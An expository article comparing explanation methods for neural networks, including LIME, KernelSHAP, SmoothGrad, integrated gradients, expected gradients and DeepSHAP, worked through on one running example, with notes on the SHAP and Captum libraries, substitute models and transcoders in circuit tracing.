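LIME and KernelSHAP fit a weighted sum to a network's outputs, while gradient methods seem only to read off slopes. But Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods from both groups solve the same kind of problem, which they call local function approximation. Each method looks for the simple model g that minimises

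E[ loss(f, g, a) ]

where f is the network, a is a randomly altered version of the input x, and E is the average over all such versions. In all eight methods, g is a weighted sum. The methods differ in the neighbourhood that supplies the altered inputs and in the loss, which measures how far g is from f.

The table applies them to the running example, f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) at (2, 0.5), with absent features set to zero. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching them off.

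| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match | Result at (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise (σ = 1.5) | Outputs | (0.24, 0.24) |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise (σ = 1.5) | Gradients | (0.24, 0.24) |
| Plain gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from 0 to x | Gradients | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Gradient times input | Points on that line very close to x | Gradients | (0, 0) |
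| LIME (width 0.25) | Random features set to 0, nearby masks count more | Outputs | (0.5, 0) |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to 0, Shapley weights | Outputs | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to 0 | Drops in output | (0.5, 0) |

The eight methods give five different answers for the same function and input. Han and colleagues argue that methods disagree because they use different neighbourhoods and loss functions.

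A "local" neighbourhood can also be wide. *GLIME* reports that LIME's altered ImageNet photographs lie about 0.7 times as far from the original as an all-zero image does, which is roughly the distance produced by setting a random half of the pixels to zero (√0.5, or 0.71).

### Matching gradients

The gradient-matching loss is the squared distance between the gradients of f and g. If g(a) = w · a + b, its gradient is w everywhere, so the task is to find the constant vector w that is closest on average to the network's gradients. Let m be the mean of those gradients. Then

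E‖∇f(a) − w‖² = E‖∇f(a) − m‖² + ‖m − w‖²

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. Only the last term depends on w, and it is smallest when w = m. With Gaussian noise around x, m is the SmoothGrad attribution. As the noise shrinks, m approaches the plain gradient. This loss can't determine b, because adding a constant to g leaves its gradient unchanged.

Integrated gradients need one more step. The altered input can be written as (z1x1, …, zdxd), so that g is a weighted sum of the z's. By the chain rule, the slope of f with respect to zi is xi · ∂f/∂xi. On the straight line from zero to x, all the z's equal the same number t, which goes from 0 to 1. Averaging the slope over t gives xi times the average of ∂f/∂xi, which is the integrated gradients formula for a zero baseline.

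The framework can also be used to design new methods. Han and colleagues propose a sparse SmoothGrad, which adds a penalty λ for each nonzero slope. By the equation above, the fit then keeps every average slope whose square exceeds λ and sets the rest to zero.

### The same slopes from outputs alone

C-LIME fits g to the network's outputs by ordinary least squares and never looks at a gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that it nevertheless gives the same slopes as SmoothGrad in expectation, if both use the same Gaussian noise. For independent noise of variance σ² in each feature, the argument runs as follows:

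1. The least-squares slope for feature i is cov(ai, f(a)) / σ².
2. Since ai has mean xi, this covariance is the average of (ai − xi) f(a).
3. The Gaussian density p satisfies ∂p/∂ai = −(ai − xi) p / σ². The slope in step 1 therefore equals −∫ f(a) ∂p/∂ai da.
4. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f and removes the minus sign. The result is ∫ p(a) ∂f/∂ai da, the average slope of f.

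Steps 2 to 4 prove Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. In the running example with σ = 1.5, SmoothGrad gives each feature the probability that a noisy input falls on the sloping part of f, which is 0.24. C-LIME divides the covariance between each feature and the output, 0.54, by the noise variance, 2.25, which also gives 0.24.

A ridge penalty λ changes the divisor from σ² to σ² + λ. This shrinks every slope by the same factor, so the ranking of the features does not change.

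Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the shared explanation changes gradually as the input changes. The upper bound on its rate of change is proportional to the network's steepest slope and inversely proportional to σ, so wider noise makes the explanation more stable.

The result doesn't cover LIME as most people run it. Ordinary LIME replaces features with a stand-in value or sorts them into bins, which is why its row in the table differs from SmoothGrad's.

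### What a gradient adds

Querying a network's output returns one number, while a backward pass returns a slope for every feature. If the network were a weighted sum of 1,000 features plus a constant, one gradient would give all the weights, whereas a regression would need 1,001 outputs to determine the weights and the constant. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that gradient methods need one or a few passes, while perturbing the input takes a number of queries at least proportional to the number of features.

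Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound on how many noisy samples are enough for a given accuracy. For d features, the bound grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for C-LIME. With a 5% chance of failure and everything else fixed, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies SmoothGrad's bound by about 1.9 and C-LIME's by about 190.

In practice, SmoothGrad and C-LIME needed far fewer samples than the bounds require. Agarwal and colleagues tested networks on simulated data and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping, with 2 to 15 features. The two methods' explanations were nearly the same by about 100 samples, and SmoothGrad's stabilised with fewer samples than C-LIME's. Narrower noise helped both methods, and on the bankruptcy data they converged more slowly when the network was less accurate. The networks had only ten nodes per hidden layer and a smooth activation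 function, which favour gradients.

Gradients lose their advantage where the function is flat. In the running example with σ = 0.5, nearly every backward pass returns a gradient of zero for both inputs. But querying the output at just two points, (0, 0) and (2, 0.5), is enough to show that f rises by 1 between them.

Slopes that vary sharply are also a problem. For example, suppose a function of one feature climbs from 0 to 1 on a ramp only 0.001 wide. With noise of σ = 1 centred on the ramp, the average slope is 0.40. SmoothGrad with 1,000 samples gives exactly 0 in about 67% of runs because no sample lands on the ramp. In the other runs it gives about 1 or more, because each sample on the ramp has a slope of 1,000 and so adds about 1 to the average. Least squares on 1,000 outputs is typically within 0.01 of the true average slope.

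If the ramp becomes a sudden jump, SmoothGrad and C-LIME are no longer equivalent. The slope is then zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad always gives 0, while C-LIME still gives 0.40. Agarwal and colleagues require only that slopes exist almost everywhere, a condition too weak to exclude this case. Ordinary ReLU networks don't produce such jumps, but decision trees and any classifier that returns only a label do.

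A user without access to the network's internals can't run a backward pass. She could estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time, but with d features that takes d + 1 output queries, which is what she wanted to avoid.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Suppose a weighted sum explains the network by fitting it closely around one input. Let D be the smallest worst-case loss that any weighted sum can achieve over all possible inputs. Han and colleagues prove that there is always another neighbourhood in which this sum's worst loss is at least D. They call this the no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in learning theory.

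The proof starts with the input where the explanation's loss is largest. That loss is at least D, because no weighted sum has a worst-case loss below D. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from x to that input.

For example, restrict the one-feature function min(1, x) to inputs between 0 and 2. Every linear explanation is off by at least 0.25 somewhere, and the best one, 0.25 + 0.5x, is off by 0.25 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The gradient at x = 1.5 corresponds to the flat line g = 1, which is exact from 1 to 2 but off by 1 at x = 0.

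The theorem is a reason not to look for one best method, but it gives little help in choosing among the available methods. The neighbourhood in the proof may contain inputs that no user cares about, and the explanation may fit most points on the line well. If the network is a weighted sum, D is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

Han and colleagues compared attribution methods on networks trained on two tables, one to predict life expectancy by country and the other to predict whether home-equity borrowers would fall behind on payments. They explained 100 predictions, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, altering those features should barely change the output. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when Gaussian noise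 was added.

In the earlier example, 3x1 − 2x2 at the point (1, 4), setting x2 to zero changes the output more than setting x1 to zero, but adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output more for x1. An evaluation that uses only one kind of alteration therefore partly determines in advance which attribution method scores best.

### Recovering a model that is already simple

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by testing for model recovery, which means that if the network already has the same simple form as g, the explanation should reproduce the network. For continuous inputs and the model 3x1 − 2x2, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass by returning the weights (3, −2). The other five methods fail because they return each weight times its input, which is (3, −8) at the input (1, 4).

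These five methods fail because their surrogate takes the mask z as its input, while the network takes the altered features. Han and colleagues suggest using the altered features as the input to both. Integrated gradients would then return the average slope along the line, (3, −2), without multiplying it by xi.

In one experiment with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy, SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

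Model recovery seems too strict as a general test of quality, because weights multiplied by inputs are more useful for explaining how a score came about. Failing the test counts against a method only if the user wants slopes.

On-off masks have a more serious weakness with continuous features, because they skip the values in between. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that only switches x between those two values detects no change, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

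Han and colleagues' advice depends on the type of input:

- **Continuous inputs.** Use SmoothGrad, plain gradients or C-LIME, or the modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input.
- **Binary inputs.** Use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, because small changes and slopes have no meaning when a feature can only be 0 or 1.
- **Other discrete inputs.** None of the eight methods is suitable in general, so design a new one with a neighbourhood of valid values.

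With binary inputs, multiplying a feature by a mask has no effect if the feature is already 0, so these methods can recover its weight only if they represent "absent" by a value other than 0.

### What stays outside, and what stays undecided

DeepLIFT doesn't fit the framework because it violates implementation invariance, meaning it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. A fit to the function's outputs or gradients can't tell such networks apart. Layer-wise relevance propagation is excluded for the same reason. Guided backpropagation is also excluded because its maps depend so little on what the network has learned. Maps of absolute slopes don't fit either, because they discard the sign and so can't recover a negative weight.

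Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM because it uses logit gradients, which can change while the probabilities stay the same. But this objection also applies to the plain gradient of a logit, which they include. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) gives a more specific reason to exclude it: Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes every position that counts against the class, so the map isn't linear in the network's output. Without that step, Grad-CAM fits into Fanale's broader framework alongside SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients.

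In local function approximation, the best explanation follows from the analyst's choice of neighbourhood, loss and class of simple models. The framework doesn't specify how to make these choices, including how wide the noise should be and what value should stand for an absent feature. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear which simple models people can interpret.

The best fit may also be a poor one. With σ = 1.5 in the running example, the best possible weighted sum has slopes (0.24, 0.24) but reproduces only about 48% of the variation in the outputs. The slopes also aren't complete, because multiplied by the distances from zero, they add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Han and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on altered inputs that it wasn't fitted to, a precaution they hadn't found in any implementation of LIME.

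Agreement between gradients and surrogates is no evidence that a feature is related to the real outcome. Gjølbye and colleagues constructed a non-linear problem with a pure noise feature, and plain gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP all gave that feature substantial importance.

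## Expected gradients and DeepSHAP in the SHAP and Captum libraries

SHAP and Captum are open-source Python libraries that offer both gradient methods and surrogates. The algorithms in SHAP come mainly from Su-In Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington and from Microsoft Research. Facebook built Captum for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues explain in *Captum* (2021) that all of the library's methods share one interface, so a user can switch between them easily.

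Both libraries also include two hybrid methods, which estimate Shapley values with backward passes instead of KernelSHAP's regression. Expected gradients (GradientExplainer in SHAP, GradientShap in Captum) uses the network's true gradients, while DeepSHAP (DeepExplainer in SHAP, DeepLiftShap in Captum) uses DeepLIFT's modified gradients.

Expected gradients and DeepSHAP address weaknesses of both surrogate models and plain gradients. A surrogate needs many queries when there are many features, whereas one backward pass computes the gradient for every feature. A plain gradient can be zero for a feature that matters, so both methods account for the whole change in the model's output between a baseline and the input. Any single baseline is somewhat arbitrary, so they average over a background set.

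### What one photograph costs

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A weighted sum with a coefficient for each number and a constant has 150,529 unknowns, so an ordinary regression needs at least that many network outputs. The SHAP explainer in TrustyAI, another explanation library, defaults to 2,048 samples plus twice the number of features, or 303,104 samples here. If an explainer filled in the missing values of each mask from 100 background photographs in turn, it would query the network about 30 million times.

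SHAP's GradientExplainer takes 200 samples by default, and each needs one forward and one backward pass. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the total is equivalent to 600 queries, about one five-hundredth of 303,104.

This comparison overstates the advantage of gradients, because 200 samples don't guarantee a precise estimate for every pixel, and few people would run a regression on single pixels. SHAP's image example for KernelSHAP first groups the pixels into super-pixels. With 50 super-pixels, TrustyAI's formula gives 2,148 queries, which take less than four times as much compute as the gradient samples.

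A single query returns the outputs for all classes, so the same 2,148 queries can explain every class. But a backward pass starts from one output, so explaining 1,000 classes with 200 samples each takes 200,000 backward passes. SHAP's `ranked_outputs` option limits the explanation to the highest-scoring classes.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured running times for an image of this size on the image network VGG19. Feature ablation took 3.4 times as long as integrated gradients with 2,990 steps on one graphics processor, but only 1.5 times as long on eight, so ablation benefits more from extra hardware. The integrated gradients runs used about 15 times as many passes as GradientExplainer does by default.

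### Expected gradients

In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced expected gradients for use during training. They wanted to penalise a network for undesirable attributions, such as ones that differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients were too slow for this. Earlier researchers had found that training with them could take up to 30 times as long, even with a single baseline.

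Averaging integrated gradients over 100 baselines with 50 steps each would take 5,000 backward passes. Erion and colleagues replaced both the baselines and the steps with random draws:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from the background set.
2. Draw a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. Run a backward pass at the point x′ + t(x − x′).
4. Multiply each feature's slope by xi − x′i.
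5. Repeat, and average the products.

In symbols,

ai = E[ (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) ]

where E is the average over all draws of x′ and t. For any one baseline, the average over t is the integrated gradients formula. Expected gradients are therefore the average of integrated gradients over the background set, and they sum to the output at the input minus the average output over that set.

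In the running example, f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), the input is (2, 0.5) and the background set contains (0, 0) and (2, 0). If a draw gives the baseline (0, 0) and t = 0.3, the point is (0.6, 0.15). Both slopes are 1 there, so the products are (2, 0.5). With the same baseline and t = 0.7, the point lies on the flat part of f and the products are (0, 0). Every draw with the baseline (2, 0) also gives (0, 0), because f stays at its maximum between that baseline and the input.

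Half of the draws use the baseline (0, 0), and 40% of those have t below 0.4, where f is still rising. The products are therefore (2, 0.5) in 20% of draws and (0, 0) in the rest, so the average is (0.4, 0.1). The outputs at the two baselines are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the attributions sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as they should.

### Defaults and sampling error

The libraries implement the same idea with very different defaults.

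| Setting | SHAP, GradientExplainer | Captum, GradientShap |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for each explanation | 200 | 5 |
| Noise added to the input | None | None |
| Background set | The user supplies it | The user supplies it |
| Help in judging the error | Option to return variances | Option to return a convergence delta |

Five samples are too few for the running example. In about 33% of runs, no sample would land on the rising part of f, and the result would be (0, 0). In another 41%, exactly one sample would land there, giving the correct answer, (0.4, 0.1), by chance. The remaining 26% would return at least (0.8, 0.2).

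A single draw of x1's product has a standard deviation of 0.8, so an average over n draws has a typical error of 0.8/√n, which is 0.36 for five draws and 0.06 for 200. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough during training, because errors average out over many training steps, but an explanation of a single prediction has no later steps to correct it.

With only two baselines, a user could run integrated gradients separately for each. Ten midpoint steps per baseline give exactly (0.4, 0.1) in 20 passes. Random draws are more useful when the background set is large, since the number of passes depends on how many samples are drawn and not on the size of the set.

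Captum's convergence delta compares the sum of the attributions with the change in output separately for each random draw, so a single delta can be far from zero even when the method is working correctly. In the example, a draw with the baseline (0, 0) gives products that sum to either 2.5 or 0, while the output changes by 1, giving a delta of 1.5 or −1. The average delta over many draws approaches zero, so a user should average the deltas before judging the result.

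Both libraries can add Gaussian noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists this noise as a step of GradientShap, but the step does nothing at the default standard deviation of zero. Captum uses the noisy input for both the path and the distance from the baseline, so noise also changes the sum of the attributions. In the running example, a standard deviation of 1.5 lowers the average output over noisy inputs from 1 to 0.70, so the attributions sum to about 0.20 instead of 0.5.

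Captum also lets users skip the multiplication in step 4 by turning off multiply_by_inputs. The result is then the average slope, (0.2, 0.2) in the example, which does not divide the output among the inputs.

### When the result is a Shapley value

Both libraries describe expected gradients as an approximation to SHAP values under two assumptions. According to SHAP's project description, the model is treated as "a linear function" between each background sample and the input, and "we assume the input features are independent". Captum's description also assumes independent features, and that "the explanation model is linear between the inputs and given baselines".

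If the network is linear over the region between a baseline and the input, including at inputs that combine features from both, each feature has the same effect regardless of the other features' values. Its Shapley value is then its slope times its change from the baseline, which is also its integrated gradients attribution. The running example isn't linear over this region. With the baseline (0, 0), changing x2 to its input value raises the output by 0.5 when x1 is 0 but has no effect when x1 is 2.

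The two methods treat that interaction differently. The Shapley value adds whole features, whereas integrated gradients correspond to the Aumann–Shapley value, which in effect cuts every feature into tiny slices and adds them evenly. With the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25) and integrated gradients give (0.8, 0.2). With the baseline (2, 0), both methods give (0, 0). Averaged over the background set, the Shapley values are (0.375, 0.125) and the integrated gradients are (0.4, 0.1).

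Linearity guarantees that the two methods agree, but they can also agree on nonlinear functions. For x1 · x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, both give each feature one half. The gap between them can also be much larger, as in the earlier comparison for min(x1, x2).

The hybrids represent absent features with a background sample drawn without regard to the features that are present, as in marginal filling. Under the independence assumption, the result agrees with the conditional average in Lundberg and Lee's definition.

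When features are correlated, expected gradients can give attributions like those of marginal filling even if every point where the gradient is computed is realistic. Suppose again that x2 always equals x1, both average zero, and the input is (2, 2). Every point on a line from a background row to the input has x1 = x2, so the network never receives an impossible input such as (2, 0). But each slope measures the effect of changing one feature alone, which would break the correlation. For the model 11x1 − 10x2, expected gradients therefore give (22, −20), the same as marginal Shapley values.

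### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT instead of sampling random points along the path. It compares the input with one background sample at a time, combines DeepLIFT's multipliers across layers using the chain rule, and averages the resulting attributions over the background set.

For the baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (0.8, 0.2). For the baseline (2, 0), the ReLU receives −1 from the baseline and −1.5 from the input, and outputs 0 both times. Its multiplier is therefore 0, and the attributions are (0, 0). The average is (0.4, 0.1), the same as for expected gradients, but computing it requires no random points on a path.

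*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) gives a theoretical justification for using a background distribution in this way. Part of the reason is that the Shapley formula is linear in v(S), the output when only the features in S are present. If v(S) is an average over background samples, its Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values for each sample alone. The paper also extends the method to chains of different models, such as a neural network that extracts features for a tree model.

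The chain rule adds error, though averaging does not, because multiplying the steps' multipliers treats each step as a straight line between its values for the baseline and the input. Captum's developers describe the result as an approximation to the SHAP values of this "linearized version of the network". In the running example, each step's output is easy to divide among its inputs, because the sum x1 + x2 has no interactions and the ReLU has only one input. Chaining the steps still gives x1 an attribution of 0.8 instead of 0.75 for the baseline (0, 0).

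Like DeepLIFT's attributions, DeepSHAP's also depend on how a network arranges its calculations. With the same background set, DeepSHAP gives (0.33, 0.17) for the earlier version of the example that caps x1 at 1, while expected gradients still give (0.4, 0.1).

The two libraries don't implement DeepSHAP identically. Captum supports only DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. SHAP also uses Shapley equations for steps that combine several values, including products, maxima and softmax. For a product uv, the share of u is

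(u − u′)(v + v′) / 2

where u′ and v′ are the values for the baseline. This repairs DeepLIFT's earlier failure on ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2) at (2, 1): each feature now gets 0.5, for the correct total of 1 instead of 2.

### Unsupported layers and the additivity check

Expected gradients work for any network that the software can differentiate, whereas DeepSHAP needs a rule for every kind of nonlinear step. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* notes under DeepLIFT that the library overrides gradients only for "a small set of non-linearities", and that its developers have to add others separately.

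SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list similar gradual additions. SHAP added support for SELU, a relative of ReLU, in TensorFlow in March 2024 and in PyTorch in May 2024. It added support for PyTorch's Identity layer in June 2025 and its Flatten layer in October 2025. Identity returns its input unchanged and Flatten only rearranges it, so even a mathematically trivial layer can need explicit support. SHAP's project page still describes DeepExplainer's PyTorch support as "preliminary".

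By default, DeepExplainer checks that the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the background set. Suppose a library didn't recognise the ReLU in the running example and used the ReLU's ordinary slope. The slope at (2, 0.5) is 0, so the attributions would be (0, 0) for both baselines. Their sum would be 0 instead of 0.5, so the check would fail.

A user can switch the check off, but an attribution that fails it by a wide margin isn't a valid DeepSHAP result. Using expected gradients or replacing the unsupported layer with a supported equivalent is safer. A very small discrepancy may come only from rounding. SHAP's March 2025 release included a fix for tight tolerances in an additivity check.

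### Choosing the background set

The background set determines what the prediction is compared with. If a fraction p of its rows are (0, 0) and the rest are (2, 0), expected gradients for the running example are p × (0.8, 0.2). An analyst could therefore make x1's attribution anything from 0 to 0.8 by changing the mix of rows, without changing the model. Anyone who publishes such attributions should report how they chose the background rows.

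A random sample of the training data is suitable for explaining why a prediction differs from the average one. A narrower sample is suitable for explaining why it differs from the average within a particular group. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of stroke for a patient aged 80. Her age may get a large attribution when she is compared with patients of all ages, but it gets exactly zero when she is compared only with other patients aged 80, because xi − x′i is zero for every row. A doctor may find the second comparison more useful, but the zero doesn't mean that the model ignores age.

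For images, a varied background can give credit to empty areas. SHAP's example for DeepExplainer uses 100 random images of handwritten digits as the background. The blank middle of a zero gets credit, as does the gap at the top of an open four. Other digits in the background have ink there, so the absence of ink can count as evidence. An all-black baseline would give those black pixels no credit.

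Averaging the background rows into one baseline can give a different result from averaging the attributions computed from each row. For example, the mean of (0, 0) and (2, 0) is (1, 0), where f is already 1. Integrated gradients from that point give (0, 0), although the average output of the two rows is only 0.5. Captum's *DeepLiftShap* documentation recommends supplying more than one baseline.

The computation DeepSHAP needs grows in proportion to the number of background samples, so SHAP's developers recommend using 100 or 1,000 random rows instead of the whole training set. With N rows, the typical error of the estimated average output falls as 1/√N and its variance as 1/N, although the developers state that the variance falls roughly as 1/√N. If half the rows of a large dataset are (0, 0) and half are (2, 0), the average output of 100 random rows is typically off by 0.05, and x1's attribution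 by 0.04. With 1,000 rows, these errors fall to about 0.016 and 0.013.

The additivity check can't detect this error, because it uses the average output of the same rows. Repeating the explanation with a different random background set is a better test. It also helps to check how many rows the software used. Since May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it uses only a sample of the supplied background data.

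### All the results for one function

The table collects the results for min(1, x1 + x2) at (2, 0.5). Methods that return slopes have no meaningful sum.

| Method | Baseline or neighbourhood | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small changes | (0, 0) | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | (0.02, 0.02) | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME | Gaussian noise, σ = 1.5 | (0.24, 0.24) | Slopes |
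| Gradient times input | Zero | (0, 0) | 0 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | No explicit baseline | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | No explicit baseline | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| LIME, width 0.25 | Masks filled with zeros | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| LIME, all masks equal | Masks filled with zeros | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 |
| KernelSHAP, all masks | (0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 |
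| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, either rule | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale, network with a cap on x1 | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 |
| Expected gradients | (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| DeepSHAP | (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| DeepSHAP, network with a cap on x1 | (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (0.33, 0.17) | 0.5 |
| KernelSHAP, all masks | (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (0.375, 0.125) | 0.5 |

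With the two-row background set, every method's attributions sum to the required 0.5, but the methods divide that total differently, so checking the sum doesn't show how far expected gradients or DeepSHAP are from the Shapley values. Sampling error can also hide this difference. For x1, expected gradients differ from the exact Shapley value by 0.025, but their typical sampling error with 200 samples is 0.06. Reducing that error to 0.025 takes about 1,000 samples.

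Erion and colleagues' 2019 experiments didn't settle how large the gap usually is. They used 18 benchmarks from the SHAP software on synthetic data with correlated features. The benchmarks keep or remove the features that a method ranks as important and fill in the missing ones in various ways. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18, but usually by a small margin, such as 3.731 to 3.667 on a benchmark where plain gradients scored 0.096. The reported significance test (p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵) treats the 18 results as independent coin flips, but they are closely related, so it probably overstates the evidence. None of the benchmarks measured the distance from exact Shapley values.

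Erion and colleagues also trained networks to have smoother attributions. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 handled noisy images better, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. This is evidence that expected gradients are useful in training, but it doesn't show whether they divide credit as Shapley values do.

### Choosing an explainer

If a user accepts Shapley values as the right way to divide credit, her choice of method depends mainly on her access to the model, the number of features and how many passes she can run.

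1. **Look for an exact shortcut.** SHAP's TreeExplainer computes exact values quickly for tree ensembles, and LinearExplainer does so for linear models with independent features.
2. **With up to about 12 features, try every subset.** Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, so a background set of 100 rows needs 409,600 queries. This requires only the model's outputs and avoids the linearity assumption. If the budget is smaller, use fewer rows or sample the subsets with KernelSHAP.
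3. **With more features and no access to gradients, group them.** Combine pixels into patches or related columns into groups, aim for a few dozen at most, and use KernelSHAP with paired masks. Repeat the run to see how much the attributions change.
4. **With many features and access to gradients, start with expected gradients.** Use at least 200 samples, which in Captum means changing the default. Double the number until the individual attributions stop changing by an amount that matters.
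5. **If that costs too much, consider DeepSHAP.** It is faster than expected gradients in SHAP, according to the library's developers, but it suits only networks whose layers the library supports. Use about 100 background rows and leave the additivity check on.
6. **Test a few predictions against exact values.** For an image, add up the pixel attributions in each of eight large patches. Then compute exact Shapley values for the patches, which takes 256 masks, or 25,600 queries with 100 background images.

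The test in step 6 is rough because the Shapley value of a patch needn't equal the sum of the Shapley values of its pixels. A large disagreement could come from the grouping or from the gradient method, but it is still a good reason to inspect the prediction with more than one explainer, especially if the ranking of the patches changes.

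## Taking gradients through a substitute model

Gradient methods can't directly explain a tree ensemble, whose output changes only in jumps at its yes/no splits, or a closed service that returns only outputs. An analyst can instead train a differentiable model to imitate the original and take the gradient of that model. This substitute can cover the whole dataset, so the analyst can train it once and reuse it for every later explanation, whereas LIME's weighted sum approximates the original only near one input.

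For their label-only classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues built the imitation from Parzen windows, which estimate the probability of class c at x from the labels that the classifier gives to nearby points:

p(c | x) = Σ(points labelled c) k(x − xj) / Σ(all points) k(x − xj)

Here k is a Gaussian of width σ that gives nearby points more weight. The estimate changes smoothly with x, so it has a gradient even where the classifier's label stays the same.

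Lemhadri and colleagues point out that such a smooth estimate can have a nonzero gradient for a feature the model never uses. Suppose a classifier returns 1 whenever x1 is positive and ignores x2, and the only two points are (−1, −1), labelled 0, and (1, 1), labelled 1. With σ = 1, the Parzen estimate for class 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x1 + x2))). Its gradient at (0, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), so x2 gets the same attribution as x1.

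They use finite differences instead:

slope for feature i ≈ [f(x + δei) − f(x − δei)] / 2δ

where ei changes only feature i. An unused feature gets exactly zero. The price is two queries per feature, or 20 with their settings, which average over ten slightly shifted points. For a tree, the answer also depends on the step δ. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, a step of 0.1 gives a slope of 5 within 0.1 of the split and 0 everywhere else. Lemhadri and colleagues therefore compute the differences at points where the prediction has just changed by an amount the user cares about, and not at the input itself.

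### A close fit can have the wrong slopes

An imitation can match the original's outputs almost perfectly and still have useless slopes. Take any smooth function f of one feature and let

g(x) = f(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x)

Suppose g(x) = f(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x). The two functions never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the added sine term is 10 cos(1000x), so their slopes can differ by up to 10. If f(x) = 3x, the slope of g repeatedly falls from 13 to −7 over a distance of about 0.003.

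Averaging the slopes over a wide enough range of inputs reduces the error. SmoothGrad multiplies the error by exp(−(1000σ)²/2), which leaves an error of up to 6.1 with σ = 0.001 and practically none with σ = 0.01.

Integrated gradients also average slopes, but with two features they can fail completely. Let f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, and suppose the substitute adds 0.01 sin(1000(x1 − x2)). The two features are equal along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the added term is zero there and the substitute's outputs match those of f. But the added term's slopes on that line are 10 and −10, so integrated gradients give (11, −9) instead of (1, 1). These attributions still sum to 2, so they pass the completeness check. KernelSHAP gives about (1.01, 0.99) on the same substitute because it uses only outputs. A substitute fitted only to outputs is therefore safer for producing more outputs with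 little compute than for computing gradients.

If the original's gradients are available, the analyst can train the substitute on them as well, which is known as Sobolev training. The loss becomes

Σj (g(xj) − f(xj))² + λ ‖∇g(xj) − ∇f(xj)‖²

where λ sets the importance of the slopes. For the one-feature ripple, the first term averages 0.00005 per point and the second averages 50λ, so training is unlikely to overlook it. Matching slopes also keeps the outputs close. If the two functions agree at one point and their gradients never differ by more than 0.1, their outputs at a distance of 2 differ by at most 0.2.

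This doesn't help with a tree ensemble, because its true slopes are nearly all zero and matching them would only push the substitute towards being flat. Finite differences over a meaningful step make better targets.

### Substitutes inside a language model

Researchers also build substitute models for networks whose gradients they can already compute. A language model's gradients pass through many neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the neurons with more interpretable units and trace the computation through those.

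The neurons belong to the MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which alternate with attention layers in a transformer and process each token's vector separately. A transcoder is a small network that receives the same vector x as an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output y:

a = JumpReLU(Wenc x), ŷ = Wdec a

JumpReLU keeps any number above a threshold and sets the rest to 0. Training minimises the squared error between ŷ and y plus a penalty on active units, so only a few units are active on any token. Researchers also call these units features, and the term "internal feature" distinguishes them from the features of the input.

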